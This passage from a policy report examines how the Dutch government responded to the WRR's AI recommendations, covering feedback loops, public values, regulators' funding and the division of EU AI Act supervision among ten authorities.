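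The final EU AI Act added a broader duty. From February 2025, organisations that use AI, including government bodies, had to ensure that staff who work with it have sufficient AI literacy. This is much weaker than a licence for officials, because the Act prescribes no exam or certificate and each organisation largely decides what is sufficient. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the duty.

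A general licence would be hard to design now that almost any official can use a chatbot to draft a letter. The case for a licence is stronger for the much smaller group who approve or supervise systems that affect people's rights. Even certifying systems has proved difficult. MPs had asked for a scientific standard for government's models and algorithms, with an information leaflet like those supplied with medicines, a comparison the WRR had also used. The Dutch government reported in July 2026 that researchers at Leiden University had concluded that a practical aid for reflection and discussion would suit government better than a uniform standard or a checklist.

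### Feedback from users and citizens

Recommendation 6 concerns two feedback loops. In one, users such as police officers, doctors and teachers tell developers how a system works in practice. The other includes the people affected by the system's use, such as suspects, patients and pupils. The WRR found that organisations tested systems thoroughly in the laboratory but much less once they were in use. Sometimes the information needed for feedback is missing. When a recruitment algorithm wrongly rejects somebody, for example, nobody sees how that person would have done the job. Contracts and commercial secrecy can also hinder feedback. The council wanted a standard for feedback and a requirement to organise it for all government AI.

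In its reply, the cabinet wrote that the draft EU AI Act would require feedback between developers, users and citizens for high-risk systems. However, the cabinet's examples covered only feedback between developers and users. Developers would have to inform users about a system's capabilities and limits, and users would have to report risks to developers. For the government's other algorithms, a 2021 guideline called for an evaluation cycle after introduction.

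The cabinet's best example of the second loop was the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions and child benefit. It consulted citizen panels of about 250 people while developing, using and evaluating algorithms. Such panels can catch confusing or unfair designs early, but they are less likely to discover that a system has misjudged a particular person, because often only that person can spot the error.

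That person first has to know that an algorithm was involved. MPs adopted a motion asking government to tell citizens whenever an automated risk selection contributed to a decision about them, and to explain how they could object. In July 2026 the Dutch government instead promised general information, saying that central government bodies would register their risk-selection algorithms and mention them in their privacy statements by the end of the year. These bodies may withhold selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. On telling individuals, the cabinet was still waiting for a study of algorithmic decisions and administrative law, and it expected to report on that study before the end of 2026.

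## Oversight capacity and the protection of public values

People who think an algorithm has treated them unfairly need a regulator that can investigate, and the regulator needs a standard for judging the system. The WRR deliberately left that standard open. Its proposals on legislation and regulators were more definite, but it did not work out what they would cost. In 2023 the cabinet created an algorithm supervisor within the AP, the data protection authority, and in 2026 it proposed dividing supervision of the EU AI Act among ten authorities.

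### Public values without a list

The cabinet had asked how AI would affect public values. The WRR organised the debate around its five tasks and described what was at stake in each. It thought a list of AI's effects on each value was impractical, because AI was still at an early stage and could spread to every part of society, so nobody could predict which values it would affect or how.

| Task | What is at stake, according to the WRR |
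|---|---|
| Demystification | Legal protection, confidence in the technology, good information and the quality of public debate |
| Contextualisation | The quality and safety of AI applications, and benefits such as better healthcare and education |
| Engagement | Equality, privacy, non-discrimination, autonomy, participation, inclusion and pluralism |
| Regulation | The legitimacy of existing legal frameworks and a social system based on shared values |
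| Positioning | Economic competitiveness and national security |

The WRR named many values, but it declined to treat them as a complete list or to assess AI against them one at a time.

An official might object that the five tasks give them little to apply. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI system to choose which recipients its inspectors visit at home. Following the tasks, the agency would ask what the system can do, how inspectors will use it, whom to consult, which rules apply and whether it depends on a foreign supplier. It could answer all these questions carefully and still not know how many wrongly chosen people are too many. The tasks would help a regulator even less, because it can only penalise the agency for breaking a rule.

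A list of values would not supply the missing number, though, and values also conflict. For example, the agency may need data on ethnicity to find out whether the system singles out an ethnic minority, but privacy law restricts the use of that data. In practice, officials and regulators apply legal rules, which the Netherlands already had in its constitution, human rights treaties and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

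The objection is stronger against the WRR's advice to ministers. The council complained that the debate about regulation paid too little attention to which values the country wanted to protect or promote, but it did not choose any itself. This is defensible, since choosing between values is a job for elected politicians, but it left ministers without a standard for judging whether their policy worked.

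The EU AI Act instead relies on lists of forbidden practices and of about thirty high-risk uses in eight areas. A list that legislators can revise is easier to enforce than five open questions. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which supports the WRR's view that nobody can foresee everything. But EU legislators added such rules before they adopted the Act, and the cabinet noted in 2022 that the European Commission would be able to adjust the high-risk categories later.

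### A broad legislative agenda

The WRR began Recommendation 7 by criticising lawmakers' focus in 2021 on separate and fairly well-defined problems, such as biased algorithms and opaque fraud detection. It wanted them to consider the whole "digital living environment", much as earlier lawmakers had to decide where cables and roads should go when electricity and cars arrived.

Its model was a 1998 policy paper on legislation for the "information superhighway", as people then called the internet. The government had studied the technology, Dutch and foreign law, and themes such as jurisdiction and law enforcement. It then proposed laws to introduce, amend or repeal, suggested what the Netherlands could contribute internationally, and ranked the work by priority.

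The WRR wanted a similar document for AI, with goals, a philosophy of governance, instruments and an implementation plan. The agenda would also list legal questions to settle soon, about automated decisions, liability, archiving and the legal status of autonomous systems. The council thought some known ambiguities were fairly easy to fix, and that uncertainty, for instance about which data organisations may use, was holding AI back.

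The WRR described the contents of the 1998 paper but not its results. In the following decades a few American companies came to dominate much of the internet, which is one of the problems that recommendation 8 addresses. A Dutch policy paper could hardly have prevented that, which is a reason to doubt how much a national agenda can achieve when the most powerful companies are foreign and much of the law is European.

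The same recommendation calls for existing regulators to strengthen their monitoring and for their findings to inform legislation. For example, if a regulator kept finding recruitment software that no rule clearly covered, it would report the gap, and officials would consider whether to clarify or change the law. A separate monitor could record the results if necessary. The WRR did not specify who would have to respond to such a report, or by when. Its chapter of recommendations also includes no budget for oversight. This is a serious omission, because looking for gaps in the law would add to regulators' existing work of looking for breaches.

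In its reply, the cabinet agreed that government had to play an active role, but saw no use in making broad choices in advance about how to regulate. It thought the right instrument depended on the context and could be a law, a guideline, a financial incentive or self-regulation. The cabinet also considered existing law broadly sound. After three studies, the government had told parliament in November 2020 that the general legal framework was adequate for algorithms, and European legislation would soon add substantially to it.

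The WRR had asked for a philosophy and a set of instruments, so the cabinet read the recommendation correctly. But a list of legal questions that need attention does not commit anyone to a particular instrument. Of the four subjects the WRR had listed, the cabinet's response to recommendation 7 discussed only liability, on which it was waiting for a European proposal. The cabinet was more receptive to learning from regulators. The covering letter from the Ministry of Economic Affairs (2022) gave them an important role in spotting where law and practice diverge, but included no procedure for acting on what they found.

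### Surveillance, suppliers and concentrated power

Recommendation 8 addresses problems that the WRR did not expect rules for individual applications to solve. Government was becoming dependent on private companies and could lose the knowledge it needed to make policy. Companies with cameras, drones and sensors might come to know more about public space than the authorities responsible for it. Many businesses made money by tracking people, and AI would let them track people more effectively. A few American companies had the resources to determine how AI developed. Dutch universities and colleges already relied on very few providers for some crucial components.

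The council wanted legislation to steer these developments. It recommended a review of the law on surveillance, faster changes to competition law, and government control over core digital facilities, which government would build itself if necessary.

Procurement was perhaps the most practical tool, since the Netherlands could use it without new legislation. A ministry or university can require privacy safeguards or the option to switch suppliers in its contracts. The WRR found purchasing policy fragmented in many areas, from education to local government, and wanted central government to coordinate the requirements. It added that procurement must not favour the major technology companies. However, long lists of requirements are easier for companies with large legal departments to meet, and the council did not explain how to avoid this problem.

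The cabinet fully agreed that the balance of power in digital markets had to change, but thought the EU could change it most effectively. It pointed to a package of European laws. The Digital Markets Act restricts how dominant platforms combine users' data, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and the Data Act would make it easier to switch cloud providers.

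This answer is reasonable for companies that operate across Europe, but weaker on matters the Netherlands can decide for itself. The cabinet's response to this recommendation leaves out procurement. It also treats surveillance almost entirely as something companies do, except where it covers the draft EU AI Act's limits on live biometric identification by police.

### The algorithm supervisor at the AP

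The cabinet did put money into supervision. It promised to set up an algorithm supervisor in 2023 and to permanently raise the AP's budget for enforcing the GDPR in the digital domain. The supervisor started in January 2023 as a new directorate at the AP. That month Van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, told the House of Representatives that the AP would receive €1 million for this task in 2023 and €3.6 million in 2024.

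Bouchallikh, an MP for the green party GroenLinks, doubted that this was enough. She cited earlier research showing that the AP needed about twice its budget for its existing tasks. Van Huffelen first read out an answer from ChatGPT, which had no information on the matter. She then said that she had discussed the budget with the AP and that there was no shortage at that moment for setting up the new task. She promised to review the supervisor's role every year.

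Both could be right, since €1 million may well be enough to start a directorate while the rest of the organisation remains short of staff. But it was a small sum for such a wide field. The Court of Audit later counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. Even the €3.6 million comes to about €8,300 per system, without counting the municipalities and companies the AP also oversees. This is a crude measure, because the directorate's job was to coordinate rather than to inspect every system itself.

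Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD was more concerned about the AP's knowledge, which she wanted to cover the sectors it dealt with as well as privacy law. She had visited a flower auction that was working on AI to move its flower carts, an application with less impact on human rights.

Other regulators have that knowledge, and the new directorate had to bring their work together. The AP itself would continue to check whether algorithms comply with the GDPR. It would also have access to government algorithms whose details are too sensitive to publish, for instance because they help the police investigate crimes.

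According to Van Huffelen, the AP, the consumer and competition authority (ACM) and the digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) use the Digital Regulators' Cooperation Platform (SDT) to work out how to divide their tasks in the digital domain, including those under the new European laws on platforms and markets. The platform therefore covers digital regulation in general, while the directorate coordinates supervision of one technology. The two overlap when a new law is about algorithms, as the EU AI Act is. Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV had been unable to find out what the platform did and pointed out that it had no website.

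### Ten authorities for the EU AI Act

The Netherlands missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating supervisors under the EU AI Act. Well before then, the RDI had already chaired a working group of more than twenty regulators, who agreed that none of them could supervise AI alone. The cabinet asked the RDI and the AP for advice, and they held workshops with the other regulators to work out what supervision would involve. Their final advice, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), followed in November 2024. It proposed a division of roles and called for money so that regulators could prepare while the cabinet drafted the legislation, because the Act was already in force and had strict deadlines.

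The cabinet presented its design seventeen months later, on 20 April 2026, in a letter from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate (2026). The design adopted most of the advice and proposed ten authorities.

| Authority | Main fields under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| AP | Most forbidden practices and transparency duties; high-risk AI in biometrics, education, employment, public services and benefits, emergency services, policing, migration and democratic processes |
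| RDI | Radio equipment; critical infrastructure, shared with the transport inspectorate |
| Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT) | Recreational boats and cableways; critical infrastructure, shared with the RDI |
| Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances, and machines and protective equipment for consumers |
| Labour Authority (NLA) | Lifts, pressure equipment, explosion-proof equipment, and machines and protective equipment for professionals |
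| Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices |
| Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) and the central bank (DNB) | Credit scoring, insurance premiums and transparency at financial institutions; the AFM also enforces two of the bans there |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI in most courts |
| Chair of the Council of State's administrative law division | AI in that division |

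The European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The RDI would be the central contact point and share coordination with the AP. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, can exchange information with the ten authorities in specific cases.

The draft implementing law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, mainly assigns these tasks. For AI in products such as lifts and toys, regulators will largely rely on the powers they already have. Conventus Law, a legal news site, points out that the Netherlands has not used the Act's limited exceptions to add requirements. The draft law is therefore far narrower than the agenda in recommendation 7.

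The way the design organises supervision is closer to what the WRR wanted. An inspectorate that knows medical devices will also check the AI inside them, and manufacturers keep a regulator they know. The design avoids a single authority, which the WRR had rejected because it would lack expertise.

The AP's share is harder to reconcile with that argument. It would have to judge systems that assess pupils, select job applicants, help process asylum claims and support the police, and these fields have little in common. The cabinet argued that no existing regulator covered them well, and that if they were divided among several regulators, each would have to build its own expertise in AI and market surveillance. It conceded that the AP would also need to understand the context in which a system operates, and expected it to make agreements with sector regulators. That compromise is sensible if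 those regulators have enough staff to answer the AP's questions.

The AP would separate its supervision under the AI Act from its supervision under the GDPR. One board member would be responsible for AI Act supervision, and the AP could not take decisions under that Act without that member's consent. This should help prevent the AP from treating every AI problem as a privacy problem, but the AP could end up investigating a system that uses personal data twice, once under each law.

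The House of Representatives' *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) contains MPs' written questions about the plan. The VVD asked why the cabinet was spreading supervision at all. JA21, a right-wing party, asked which regulator would lead when powers overlapped, and the Christian democratic CDA asked how citizens and companies would know where to go.

Two of the regulators have already disagreed in this way. In its June 2026 assessment, *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the AFM supported much of the draft but objected to how it divided powers between the AFM and DNB, arguing that this would hinder effective supervision. The AFM and DNB have shared the financial sector for more than twenty years, so newer combinations, such as the AP with the regulators for schools or workplaces, could easily have similar problems.

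### Money, staff and deadlines

In April 2026 the cabinet still had no figure for the cost of this oversight, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate gave no staff numbers. The ten authorities were working out what they would need, and the cabinet left open whether they would get extra money or have to take it from existing tasks. In written questions from the House of Representatives to the state secretary for economic affairs, the left-wing party PRO called it unrealistic to expect costs not to rise. D66 asked whether the regulators had enough technical expertise, and whether the cabinet agreed that their existing work must not suffer.

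These doubts are well founded, because the regulator will often be the first outsider to examine a system. Among the high-risk uses in the AP's portfolio, only biometric systems may need approval from an external certifier. Developers of software for schools, recruitment or the police can assess their own compliance.

The cabinet will not send the bill to parliament until it has secured all the funding. Until the law takes effect, the authorities have no formal powers under the EU AI Act, even though its bans on practices such as manipulative AI have applied since February 2025. But the ACM can already act against algorithms that mislead consumers, and the AP can act against unlawful use of personal data.

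The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to reduce the burden on businesses, and the Dutch cabinet expected these amendments to delay some of the dates. Agent Liability's *Netherlands AI regulation AP operators guide 2026* (2026), an online compliance guide, gives 2 December 2027 as the proposed date for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The EU had not yet adopted the change when the guide appeared. The transparency duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026.

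A postponement gives Dutch regulators time to recruit, but job applicants and benefit claimants have to wait longer for protection. The cabinet's reliance on European legislation also has the drawback that the Netherlands cannot set the timetable alone.

The Act also obliges member states to set up a "sandbox", in which regulators advise developers on how to comply before a product reaches the market. The ten Dutch authorities plan to run one together for all sectors. They will offer legal and technical advice but cannot suspend any rules. In return, they see new systems early and learn which questions developers struggle with. This part of the plan comes closest to the WRR's idea of passing regulators' findings on to legislators, although its main purpose is to help companies. PRO still had to ask how the cabinet would collect reports of problems with the new supervision system and when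 it would evaluate that system.
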